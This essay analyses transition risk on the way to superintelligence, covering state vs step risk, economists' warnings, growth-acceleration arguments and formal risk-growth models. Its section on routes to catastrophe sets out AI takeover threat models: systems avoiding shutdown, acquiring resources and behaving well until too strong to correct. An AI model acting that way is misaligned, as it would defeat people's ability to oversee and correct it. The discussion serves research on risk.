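# Transition risk in the move to a superintelligent or post-scarcity economy

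## What transition risk means

Transition risk is the risk of moving into a new state, as opposed to the risk of remaining in the old one. Here the new state is an economy, possibly a very rich one, in which machines far more capable than people do most of the work. *Import AI 445*, an issue of Clark's newsletter on AI research, quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom on the "tremendous upside" for people now alive, and for humanity's long-term survival, if the transition goes well (Clark, 2026). Even if the new economy would be good for people, they could lose their livelihoods, their say in government or their lives before they reached it.

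Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) define superintelligence as "AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

### State risk and transition risk

Bostrom set out the distinction in chapter 14 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), under the names "state risk" and "step risk". His step risk is the same thing as the transition risk of chapter 7 of *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book on existential risk, as *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* points out. (Climate finance uses "transition risk" for something else, the losses that firms and lenders may suffer as economies give up fossil fuels.)

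A state risk comes from being in some condition, and it adds up with the time spent there. Asteroids are the standard example. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains that, unless somebody learns to deflect them, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because there is one more year in which it could happen.

A transition risk comes from a change itself and exists only while the change is under way. The usual example is the creation of the first superintelligent system. Bostrom argued that if the system's abilities grow very fast, the danger depends on what its builders prepared beforehand, and may depend very little on whether the growth takes milliseconds or hours. He compared it to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the risk.

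Delay always adds state risk, because asteroids, pandemics and wars have more time to occur. Its effect on transition risk depends on how people use the time. Transition risk falls if researchers learn how to control powerful systems, stays the same if nobody does anything useful, and can rise if, for instance, computer chips pile up while research on control stands still. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's chapter, gives two reasons why abundant hardware is dangerous: developers can succeed by brute force with less understanding of what they are building, and small, less careful projects can join in.

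So whether delay is wise depends on how large the state risk is relative to the transition risk. In 2014, Bostrom thought an existential catastrophe within a decade was very unlikely if technology stayed frozen at its level then, so waiting ten years would add little risk and might allow time for a good deal of preparation.

Kenzi Amodei, whose objections the same notes summarise, doubted the premise. Astronomers can detect about 10<sup>22</sup> stars but have found no trace of an alien civilisation, so some step between the birth of a star and a civilisation that spreads visibly through space must be extraordinarily hard to get past. This step is called the Great Filter. If it lies ahead of humanity, runaway AI is unlikely to be it, because an AI that spread across the galaxy would be as visible as its makers would have been. The filter would then more likely be some other danger that comes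 before superintelligence, and waiting would be riskier than Bostrom supposed. The argument is ingenious but rather fragile. The hard step may lie in the past, for example in the origin of life, and as one participant in the reading group replied, an AI could destroy its makers and never spread beyond their planet.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom now measures state risk from the standpoint of people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. Since all of these people will die if nothing changes, even a high probability of catastrophe can be worth accepting. For many settings of his model, the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment. His preface to the online version warns that the paper leaves out the standpoint of minimising existential risk,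 which would matter to an overall verdict. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, finds the paper's accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants the opposite policy. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes its July 2026 proposal to delay superintelligence to 2040. The disagreement is partly about facts, such as how quickly safety research improves, and partly about whose deaths count as the risk of waiting, which safety research cannot settle.

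### By the transition or by the century

Some writers go further and treat nearly all existential risk as transition risk. The EA Forum entry argues that most existential risk comes from human activity rather than nature, and that risks of human origin tend to be step risks, so most of the danger lies in entering new states. The second premise is weak because nuclear weapons are of human origin but pose a risk for as long as they exist.

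The invention of nuclear weapons was a transition that left behind a lasting state risk, which rises and falls with politics. In October 1962, seventeen years after the first bombs, an American warship dropped low-explosive depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface near Cuba. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) describes its crew as out of radio contact, unsure whether war had already begun, and fainting from carbon dioxide in heat of 45 to 60 °C. In *The Precipice revisited* (2024), Ord judges that the risk has grown since he wrote the book, because of the Russian invasion of Ukraine and a possible new arms race.

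People who prefer to measure risk by the century expect each powerful technology to add another permanent hazard, and see no particular reason to think the next one will make the world safer. Those who prefer to measure it by the transition reply that a very long future is unlikely, whatever anyone does, unless some arrangement of a technologically advanced society can bring the yearly risk very close to zero. If such an arrangement exists, what matters is whether humanity reaches it in time, so they count all the danger met on the way, including years of exposure to nuclear war, as part of the transition risk.

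A society could settle at a constant risk of, say, one per cent a century, and it would then last ten thousand years on average. Most people would call that a success, but Ord is interested in survival over millions of years. He calls the safe condition "existential security", and it requires a very low risk. *What is existential security?* calculates that a risk of one in 100 trillion per year, sustained for a trillion years, adds up to about one per cent.

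The disagreement is therefore smaller than it looks, at least for anyone concerned with the next century or so. Both counts seem necessary for the arrival of superintelligence. Some of the danger would come once, with the first systems that nobody can overrule. But, like the invention of the atomic bomb, the change could also leave lasting dangers, such as new weapons that every later government has to keep out of use.

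### Survival, welfare on the way, and who owns what afterwards

The rich economy at the end of the transition is often called post-scarcity, meaning that most goods and services take almost no human labour to produce. Some things, such as land near the sea, remain scarce and still have a price.

How people fare in such an economy depends on how its income is divided. The labour share is the part of national income that workers receive as wages, and the capital share is the part that goes to the owners of machines, buildings, land and firms. In a hypothetical country with an income of 100, workers get 60. Machines then raise the country's income to 1,000 at constant prices, while the labour share falls from 60 per cent to 5 per cent, so total wages fall to 50. If the number of workers stays the same, the average real wage (the wage adjusted for price changes) falls by a sixth, even though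 the country is ten times as rich. People who own no capital would need some other claim on the remaining 950.

It helps to ask separately whether humanity survives, how people fare during the change, and who owns and decides afterwards, because a transition can go well in one respect and badly in another. For example, the new systems could stay under control and ownership could end up widely spread, but office work could disappear in five years while governments take twenty to agree on how to support the people who did it. Humanity would survive and the final settlement would be fair, but a generation would have gone through something like a depression. Alternatively, the company or state that controls the machines could pay everyone a generous income from the first day. People would live very well during the change, but they would have no labour to withhold and no shares to vote, and the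 payments would last only as long as the payer wanted. A widely shared and well-governed boom could also end in an engineered pandemic that threatens human survival.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a similar distinction. Besides the danger from AI itself, it lists other problems that we should not expect to turn out well by default, including takeover by whichever humans control superintelligence and the allocation of newly valuable resources.

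The separation is imperfect. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord described a "world in chains", in which a totalitarian regime has gained global power and holds people in extremely constrained lives. He counts this as an existential catastrophe even though everyone is alive, because humanity might never escape. In such an extreme case, a bad outcome over who holds control is as permanent as extinction. A bad transition can also endanger survival. In the same interview, Ord treated mass unemployment as a "risk factor", meaning something that might not itself destroy humanity's prospects but makes other disasters more likely. If AI displaced most intellectual and physical labour, he suggested, governments unsure how to support people without wages might turn to radical policies, and the strain would leave them less able to deal with other threats. He raised this as a worry, drawing a comparison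 with the ideologies of the twentieth century, and did not claim to have measured the risk.

### "We Must Act Now"

Until recently, mostly philosophers and AI researchers worried about the transition itself. In July 2026 a large part of the economics profession joined them. The four-sentence statement "We Must Act Now" says that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. It lists large-scale job displacement among the risks and major gains in living standards among the opportunities. It says economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now to understand the economics and to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI towards complementing people.

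Four economists organised the statement: Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of Toronto, Anton Korinek of Virginia and Tom Cunningham of METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's press release of 13 July, *We Must Act Now* (2026), counted more than 200 signatories, including sixteen Nobel laureates. Two days later, Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) put the number near 2,000, including Paul Krugman on the left and Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen on the right. Signatories who work for AI companies include OpenAI's chief financial officer Sarah Friar, Google DeepMind's chief scientist Jeff Dean and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, according to *Top economists, AI leaders warn of rapid economic upheaval*. Korinek is on leave from his university to lead economic studies at Anthropic, according to Buie-Moltz's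 *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy* (2026).

Axios calls the statement "tight and vague" and thinks this is how the organisers got such broad agreement. The statement gives no probabilities and proposes no specific policy. The only bad outcome it mentions is job loss. It doesn't mention extinction or who will own the machines, although Agrawal warned in the press release that AI might severely concentrate wealth. The statement shows that many prominent economists now think a very fast transformation is possible, but not how likely they think it is.

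John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution thought the call to act was premature. He objected that policymakers were being asked to steer AI "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine, and said that steering had destroyed nuclear power. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who signed the statement, replied that the present pursuit of AGI is in effect a programme for pushing people out of meaningful work, so choosing to leave it alone would also harm people. Cochrane has a point about the vagueness, but the statement asks for understanding as well as guardrails. Historians can also check how workers fared in the decades when steam spread.

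### Evidence about an event without a precedent

Ord told Fitch that the ordinary methods of estimating probabilities fail for existential risk. To estimate a chance of about one per cent, a scientist might want a thousand trials and ten bad outcomes, but nobody can run an existential catastrophe even once and learn from it. Researchers have to reason from the best available evidence instead, and Ord conceded that this can lead to overreaction.

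Researchers have to rely mostly on argument and formal models to study whether humanity would survive the transition. An argument can show that a danger is possible and which premises it depends on, but is a poor way to estimate how probable the danger is. A formal model makes the premises exact and shows how much the result changes when one of them changes, but its numbers are only as good as its assumptions. History provides very little evidence about human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it.

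History provides much more evidence about welfare and ownership. Some records of wages, heights and deaths survive from industrialisation, the spread of farming and the collapse of communism, but these cases are limited as evidence because human labour remained necessary afterwards. Studies of sudden shocks, such as a flood of imports into one region, can isolate cause and effect far better, though the rest of the country could still absorb the people who left. Trials of income without work can show what people do with the money, but not what happens to a state that no longer needs its citizens' taxes.

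Current data have the great advantage of being about AI itself, but they cover an early stage, and different measures disagree. *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a comparison by Torsten Slok, chief economist of Apollo Global Management, of five measures of how "exposed" a job is to AI. Some track what workers use AI for and others what it could do in theory. They diverge most for the jobs that people most expect to be at risk, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers. Of these sources, only forecasts directly estimate when the change will come and how large it will be. Forecasts about next year's employment can be checked against what happens, but a forecast of extinction is harder to check because nobody would survive to confirm it.

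## Arguments that fast change endangers survival

People who think a fast transition is dangerous argue that advanced AI would speed up technology enormously, while the people and institutions that have to cope with new technology would speed up far less. The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse defend both claims in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the Forethought paper that lists problems besides AI itself.

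### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument starts from research labour. The world's human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. In 2025, they estimated that the cost of running an AI model of a given ability was falling about tenfold each year, while the computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5 times. Together, these trends would multiply the number of copies that could be run by 25 each year. If AI systems ever do as much research as all human researchers combined, and the trends hold, they will do 25 times as much a year later.

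Trends like these often end, but the argument can hold even if growth slows sharply. In the paper's conservative case, power shortages stop training runs from growing, and AI systems do not speed up their own improvement. Once AI research effort matches human effort, it still grows fivefold each year, or about ten-million-fold over a decade.

"A century in a decade" means that ten years bring as much technological progress as a hundred years at the recent pace. This takes far more than ten times as many researchers, for two reasons: people working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts, and the easy discoveries come first. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard formula from growth economics,

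*g* = α *S*<sup>0.75</sup> *A*<sup>−2.4</sup>

where *g* is the yearly growth rate of technology, *S* is research effort, *A* is the level technology has already reached and α is a constant. Because of the exponent 0.75, progress goes ten times as fast only if effort rises about 21.5 times. Because discoveries become harder as *A* rises, effort must then grow by 40 per cent a year, ten times its present rate, to keep up the pace. Over ten years this comes to 21.5 × 1.4<sup>10</sup>, or roughly 620 times the original effort. The conservative case supplies ten million times, which in this model buys more than three hundred years of progress.

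The calculation assumes that AI will match human researchers and that thinking can largely replace experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the first is likely within two decades and possible much sooner. The second is limited by physical work, since a drug trial takes months even if its designers are brilliant, and a new laboratory has to be built. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the requirement to a factor of ten thousand. They also argue that abundant thinking would lead to better experiments and more use of simulation, and that mathematics and computer science could advance rapidly even if medicine made no progress.

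The allowance is a guess, and one of the paper's footnotes shows how much depends on it. If the remaining experiments have to run one after another, the pace of progress would rise only with the logarithm of research effort. Ten million times the effort would then make progress about thirteen times as fast, even before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that on this assumption the case "no longer seems clear". I am therefore less confident than they are that a century of progress in a decade is likely, though the objection doesn't rule it out.

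### Growth has sped up before

Economic history offers another reason to take a sudden acceleration seriously. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson divides the past into three "growth modes": foraging, farming and industry. The world economy doubled at a roughly steady rate within each mode, and each new mode was much faster than the last.

Nobody recorded world output before the last century or two, so Hanson relied on estimates by the economic historian Brad De Long, who had inferred output from population. For most of history people lived close to subsistence, and greater output mostly meant more people. Hanson replaced De Long's oldest figures with newer population estimates, which gave him 54 data points over two million years, and looked for the growth curves that fit them with the smallest errors. A simple model adds several exponential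 curves together. His preferred model also allows a new growth mode to replace the old one sharply or blend with it slowly.

| Growth mode | Doubling time, preferred model | Doubling time, simple sum |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 230,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years | 860 years |
| Unnamed mode, from about 1730 | none | 58 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 15 years |

In Hanson's preferred model, the economy doubled about 250 times as fast under farming as under foraging, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. Another jump of similar size would shorten the doubling time to between one and three weeks. A revised version of the paper from December 2000 gives a doubling time of days, although Hanson writes there that the pattern only "weakly suggests" such a change within a century.

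Three modes contain only two jumps. Hanson gets a third by treating the growth of animal brains over 550 million years as an earlier mode, though he grants that brain size is not obviously a kind of economic output. The results also depend heavily on the choice of model. With the simple sum, the next doubling time could be anything from a few weeks to four years. The preferred model put the start of the next mode at 1976 or 1996. Even the 6.3-year doubling time for industry is a projection of how fast the economy will grow once the change to industry is complete. The economy has not been approaching that speed. It was doubling about every fifteen years when Hanson wrote, and it then took from 2000 to 2019 to double again, according to Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*.

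Other economists find different turning points. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, studied total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantity of labour and capital does not explain. He found that it rises by roughly equal amounts, except that the amounts increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, also found strong evidence against exponential growth in productivity. Their measure differs from Hanson's, so they do not refute him, but the number of "modes" depends on the measure and the curve a researcher chooses.

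In Roodman's model, the growth rate rises smoothly with the size of the economy, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions are fluctuations along the way rather than the start of new growth modes. Extended forward, the model reaches infinite output, with a median date of 2047. Roodman knows this is physically impossible and takes it as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and could either take off or collapse. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a similar curve to population and concluded that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, but population growth has since fallen to about 1 per cent a year.

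The pace of economic growth has jumped by a huge factor twice before, and hardly anyone expected it. We cannot predict from those two jumps when a third will come or how large it will be.

### Why uneven speed is the problem

Forethought illustrates the danger by imagining the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the ten years after 1925. Astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Vasily Arkhipov, an officer on the Soviet submarine near Cuba, has less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing the nuclear torpedo. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been different and "filled with far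 more risks".

Faster change becomes dangerous when technology speeds up and people do not. If everything in the Cuban Missile Crisis had moved ten times as fast, including the ships, the telegrams and Kennedy's thinking, it would have ended the same way. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest imagining the reverse, with technology advancing at its historical pace but everybody awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

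Institutions have fixed timetables too. In the United States, the regulator held a key meeting on the first Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, perhaps partly because it must give at least fifteen days' notice of such meetings.

I think the missile crisis is a slightly misleading example. Its length depended mainly on ships and on two leaders' willingness to wait, so faster research alone would not have forced Kennedy to settle a naval blockade in a day. Faster research would shorten the time between inventing a weapon and facing the first crisis over it. Governments had seventeen years between Hiroshima and the blockade of Cuba to learn something about living with the bomb. At ten times the speed, they would have had about twenty months. The argument holds in this form, because officials still learn from mistakes at the pace of careers, elections and treaty negotiations.

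### Routes to catastrophe

AI takeover is the most discussed way that fast change could endanger survival. An AI system with almost any goal has reasons to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources, because both would help it achieve that goal. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a thought experiment attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine asked to prove a famous mathematical conjecture takes over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers. Developers have corrected models by having people notice and penalise bad behaviour. That stops working once people cannot follow what a system is doing, and a system that expected correction could behave well until it was too strong to stop. Rapid progress leaves less time before people can no longer check what AI systems are doing.

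Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), add that there may be no second attempt. Engineers usually learn from failure, as when they redesign a rocket that exploded. But the first real test involves an AI system that could overpower humanity, and every earlier test involves weaker ones. People disagree about how much researchers can learn from those weaker systems. If abilities grow gradually, researchers may see many small failures and repair their causes. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such repairs to fail when a system is much more capable and has a real opportunity to win. They are right that success with weak systems proves little about strong ones. But to conclude that the first attempt will fail, they also need their premise that present training methods give AI systems goals nobody intended.

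Fast change could also endanger survival by making new means of destruction easy to obtain. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where white balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He asks what would have happened if physicists had found an easy way to make an atomic bomb, such as passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. In reality, a bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. If anyone could build one at home, a handful of people who wanted mass murder could ruin a city every week, and no existing police force could watch everybody.

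Faster technological progress makes a disaster more likely if people could have used the extra time to protect themselves, or to develop a defence before the dangerous technology arrived. Against engineered pathogens, for instance, governments could stockpile protective equipment, track new infections and install ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air. If a technology would destroy civilisation whenever it was invented, faster progress would only make the disaster happen sooner.

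Pathogens seem the most serious candidate because they copy themselves, so a small group would not need factories to produce them. Forethought also considers insect-sized armed drones and calculates that one for every person on Earth would fit in a large aircraft hangar. The calculation mistakenly halves the volume of each drone, but eight billion would still just fit. Powering and guiding the drones would surely be harder than storing them. Forethought thinks a nuclear winter is unlikely with today's arsenals, but much likelier if automated industry allowed states to build many times more warheads. New technology can also give states a reason to use the weapons they have. If a country were about to acquire a perfect missile defence, which would let it attack without fear of retaliation, its rival might strike first.

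A third possibility is that a few people seize power. Dictators still depend on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides, but an automated army might do neither. Rapid growth could also turn a short lead into an overwhelming one. If two economies follow the same path a year apart, the ratio between their sizes stays the same when the growth rate is constant but widens when it keeps rising. In Forethought's toy example, an economy grows as e to the power of *t*<sup>2</sup>, and a country one period ahead is about 20 times as large as its rival after the first period and 150 times after the second. The example leaves out copying, which has often helped poorer countries catch up. An irreversible worldwide seizure of power would produce what Ord calls a "world in chains".

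Early decisions could become permanent even without a coup. Russia expanded its territory about fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better weapons, and still holds most of it. The first state or company to build industry in space might secure a far greater advantage without attacking anyone. A regime could also preserve a copy of a perfectly loyal AI model and keep restoring it, so that its AI systems never became disloyal.

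These last cases show that the paper covers more than survival. MacAskill and Moorhouse count something as a "grand challenge" if how people handle it changes the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand. Many things could meet that test without threatening anyone's life, so a long list of grand challenges is not in itself evidence of a high risk of extinction.

### Sudden and accumulating catastrophe

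Most of these routes end in a single decisive event. Kasirzadeh thinks this leaves out another possibility, in which many smaller harms weaken society until an otherwise manageable shock brings it down. She calls the first type of risk decisive and the second accumulative.

Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and political opposition has kept a universal basic income from working. Fake videos and tailored propaganda have made it hard to agree on facts. Governments watch their citizens closely, and household devices give hackers a way into essential networks. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments that no longer trust one another cannot organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

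This scenario does not require an AI that wants power, so it avoids the disputed premises about AI goals. Its weakness is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is much more closely connected, citing the spread of Covid-19 and its economic effects. The pandemic does show how quickly problems can spread, but most economies and supply chains then recovered. For the collapse to be existential, there must be some reason why the survivors could never rebuild, and close connections alone do not provide one. The scenario is much more convincing as an account of how millions might die, or of how a society might become unable to handle a pandemic or a war.

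The two types also call for different precautions. Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight of advanced AI to guard against a decisive catastrophe, similar to the control of nuclear weapons. For an accumulating one, she wants a network of regulators who watch different sectors and share warnings, as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. Gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence, could likewise happen without a decisive event.

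### Could AI help society keep up?

The obvious reply is that faster technology would bring faster help. If developers build superintelligent systems that do what people want, those systems could design vaccines, draft treaties and advise governments. If developers fail, the AI takes over and the other problems hardly matter. Either way, it seems, people should work on controlling AI and leave the other problems until later.

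MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some problems can be left to later AI systems. They see little point in searching by hand for a drug that AI will find in an afternoon, and they would postpone most work on very advanced nanotechnology. But some dangers may arrive before the AI systems that could help with them. A leader with moderately capable AI could take over a country before anyone builds superintelligence, and would then control the later systems that might have been a remedy. They think this could happen earlier than a takeover by AI, since it is easier for AI to help people who already have power than to seize power on its own. Convincing propaganda could also spread before governments have AI systems that help them deal with it.

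Other opportunities may disappear as the technology improves. Neither the United States nor China now knows which will lead, so each might prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of future resources to a 20 per cent chance of everything. Once one side has won, it no longer has that reason to share. Leaders and institutions also change slowly. Politicians and chief executives hold office for years, new institutions take years to negotiate, and the main treaty on outer space has lasted almost sixty years with little change.

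The bargain between rivals is the weakest of these examples. A promise made before the rivals know who will win achieves little if the winner can break it afterwards, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very hard. They suggest that AI might help to enforce them, but then the agreement has to wait for the technology it was meant to precede. The case for acting early against coups is stronger because it needs no foreign partner. Almost everyone in a democracy can agree today that no small group should control an automated army.

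Security rules may also keep officials from using the best AI systems, and leaders may take only the advice they like. Even so, AI advisers would relieve some of the pressure on human judgement, and the comparison with people who are awake for less than two hours a day does not account for this help.

### Will slow adoption give society decades?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that change will be so fast. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they distinguish between inventing new methods, building useful products, and getting firms and governments to adopt those products. Adoption is slow because people have to change how they work. Factory owners took decades to gain much from electric motors because they first had to redesign their buildings and production around them. Safety concerns slow adoption further. An AI tool for predicting sepsis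 looked accurate in its maker's own tests but missed about two thirds of cases when researchers checked it in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and they favour making society more resilient over drastic measures to prevent superintelligence.

This is a good reason to doubt that hospitals, schools and law firms will all change within a few years, but MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument does not require them to. They say that a century of technological progress might take time to spread, and that they are not predicting a doubling of average incomes within the decade.

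The threat to survival depends heavily on how many people have to adopt a technology before it becomes dangerous. Mass unemployment requires thousands of employers to change their practices, whereas an engineered pandemic requires only one laboratory. An AI system could escape from the company that built it before any customer had bought it. Slow adoption may even put defenders at a disadvantage if attackers use new tools immediately while hospitals and power companies wait for approval.

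The reply is still relevant to the early part of the argument, because people also have to reorganise research. Scientists must build laboratories, run trials and decide which results to trust. If those steps are as slow to change as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, a century of progress will not happen in a decade. Drones and automated armies also need factories, and armed forces have to learn how to use them.

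In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published an article with Daniel Kokotajlo and others who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. The two sides agreed that a strong form of AGI, developed and deployed in the near future, would not be a normal technology. They still disagreed about whether that was likely.

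## Models of growth speed and the chance of survival

MacAskill and Moorhouse think a faster transition would be more dangerous. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner reach nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that speeding up all technology usually makes humanity more likely to survive in the long run.

Their model is based on the hazard rate, the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. The hazard added up over time is the cumulative risk *X*, and the chance of survival is e<sup>−*X*</sup>. For example, a hazard of 1 per cent a year for ten years gives a cumulative risk of 0.1 and a 90.5 per cent chance of survival. Over an endless future, humanity has a chance of surviving only if *X* is finite, so the hazard must fall towards zero quickly enough to keep it finite. If the hazard stayed at one in a million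 a year forever, a catastrophe would be certain to happen eventually.

### Less time at each dangerous level

In the simplest version of the model, the hazard depends only on the level of technology. A society that can engineer pathogens but cannot yet detect new diseases is at a dangerous level, and one that can do both may be safer. The risk at each level is the hazard there multiplied by the time spent there, so

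*X* = ∫ δ(*A*) / *s*(*A*) d*A*

where *A* is the level of technology, δ(*A*) is the hazard at that level and *s*(*A*) is the speed at which society passes through it. Doubling the speed halves the time at each level and therefore halves the risk.

Faster progress can make the next few years more dangerous, because it brings risky technologies sooner. But society would have reached those technologies anyway, and faster progress also gets it past them sooner. If the hazard never falls far enough for *X* to be finite, a temporary acceleration doesn't change the chance of survival, because catastrophe is certain either way. Stopping progress altogether is the worst choice in this model, because the hazard then stays above zero forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its 1924 condition. The hazard may have been much lower then, but people would have to live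 through the nuclear standoffs again, and if this happened enough times, one of the standoffs would presumably end in disaster.

The result concerns whether a catastrophe ever happens. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) acknowledge in slides for an economics conference that someone who cares mainly about the next thirty years might reasonably prefer to stay at a fairly safe level. The result also depends on the acceleration lasting. If a country gains ten years and then slows until it is back on its old schedule, it has spent more time at the later levels, which may be the dangerous ones.

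### When speed itself is dangerous

The danger may also come from developing a technology, as with the first test of a superintelligent system. To allow for this, Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a more general formula:

hazard = *k* × *A*<sup>α</sup> × *s*<sup>ζ</sup> × *x*<sup>β</sup>

The constant *k* sets the overall scale, *A* is again the level of technology, and *s* is the speed at which it rises. The exponent α measures how much more dangerous advanced technologies are than earlier ones. The variable *x* is the share of possible consumption that people enjoy. They give up the rest for safety, for instance by paying for disease monitoring or banning a profitable but risky product. The exponent β measures how strongly these sacrifices reduce the hazard. The exponent ζ (zeta) measures how the hazard responds to speed. When ζ is zero, speed adds no danger of its own and only state risk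 remains.

Suppose first that nobody gives up anything for safety, so *x* is 1. Each unit of technology takes 1/*s* units of time to develop, so its risk is proportional to *s*<sup>ζ−1</sup>. Acceleration therefore lowers cumulative risk if ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged if ζ equals 1, and raises it if ζ is above 1.

Suppose a society has ten equally dangerous units of technology to develop and faces a hazard of 1 per cent a year at speed 1. Developing all ten takes ten years at speed 1 and one year at speed 10.

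| ζ | Yearly hazard at speed 10 | Survival at speed 1 | Survival at speed 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90.5% | 99.0% |
| 0.5 | 3.2% | 90.5% | 96.9% |
| 1 | 10% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| 1.5 | 31.6% | 90.5% | 72.9% |

When ζ equals 1, the danger is like that of Russian roulette, which depends on how many times someone pulls the trigger and not on how quickly. Bostrom's urn works the same way if each draw carries a fixed risk. ζ would be above 1 if running several experiments at once were more dangerous than running them in sequence, for example because the people who check new AI systems could not keep up. This is one way to express MacAskill and Moorhouse's worry about slow institutions. Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave the value of ζ open, and it is hard to think of an experiment that would measure it for superintelligence.

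State risk and transition risk can also occur together. Suppose the society in the example faces an annual hazard of 1 per cent at any speed, plus 0.25 per cent multiplied by the square of its speed. Its chance of survival is 80.9 per cent at half speed, 88.2 per cent at speed 1, 90.5 per cent at speed 2 and 77.1 per cent at speed 10. Speed 2 is the safest, and the chance of survival falls as the society moves slower or faster than that.

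This is close to the conclusion of the December 2025 version of the paper, in which Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) write that the growth rate with the least risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, adds that this rate can be finite but is above zero whenever there is any state risk. The newsletter itself concludes that risk "is outrun", which goes too far, because a society already growing faster than the safest rate would reduce its risk by slowing down.

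### Becoming rich enough to be careful

None of this gives a reason to expect the hazard will ever fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give one by adding a planner, an imaginary decision-maker who chooses *x* at every moment to give people the best expected lives. The planner may discount the future heavily.

The result depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and well-being cannot rise above a fixed ceiling no matter how much people consume.

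A poor society accepts dangerous technologies because it badly needs the income. As it gets richer, extra consumption matters less and a catastrophe would destroy more, so the planner gives up a growing share of income for safety. The hazard first rises and then falls, a pattern Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an "existential risk Kuznets curve", by analogy with pollution that gets worse as a country industrialises and improves once people are rich enough to care about it. Aschenbrenner's solo early draft, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2019), suggested that humanity may now be near the top of the curve, able to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on preventing it.

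With an ideal planner, faster growth also brings the richer and more careful society sooner and, by promising a better future, gives the planner more reason to protect it today. But humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if γ is above 1. Otherwise consumption remains so attractive that the planner never reduces the hazard fast enough.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, γ is 1.5 and technology grows by 2 per cent a year. It starts in 1949, when the superpowers could first have fought a nuclear war. The hazard is about 0.1 per cent a year today, peaks at just under 0.2 per cent around 2049 and then slowly declines. The chance of surviving from now on is about 65 per cent. The simulation is an illustration rather than a forecast. Trammell and Aschenbrenner took today's hazard from the Stern Review, a British report on the economics of climate change, and chose some of the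 other numbers to make the curve easy to see.

A sudden leap of ten years in technology raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity skips ten years of hazard. The decade after the leap is slightly more dangerous than the next decade would have been without it, with about a 1.3 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 1.1. The gain is small compared with what direct protection could do, since even halving the hazard for only the next twenty years would help slightly more than the leap, on the simulation's figures.

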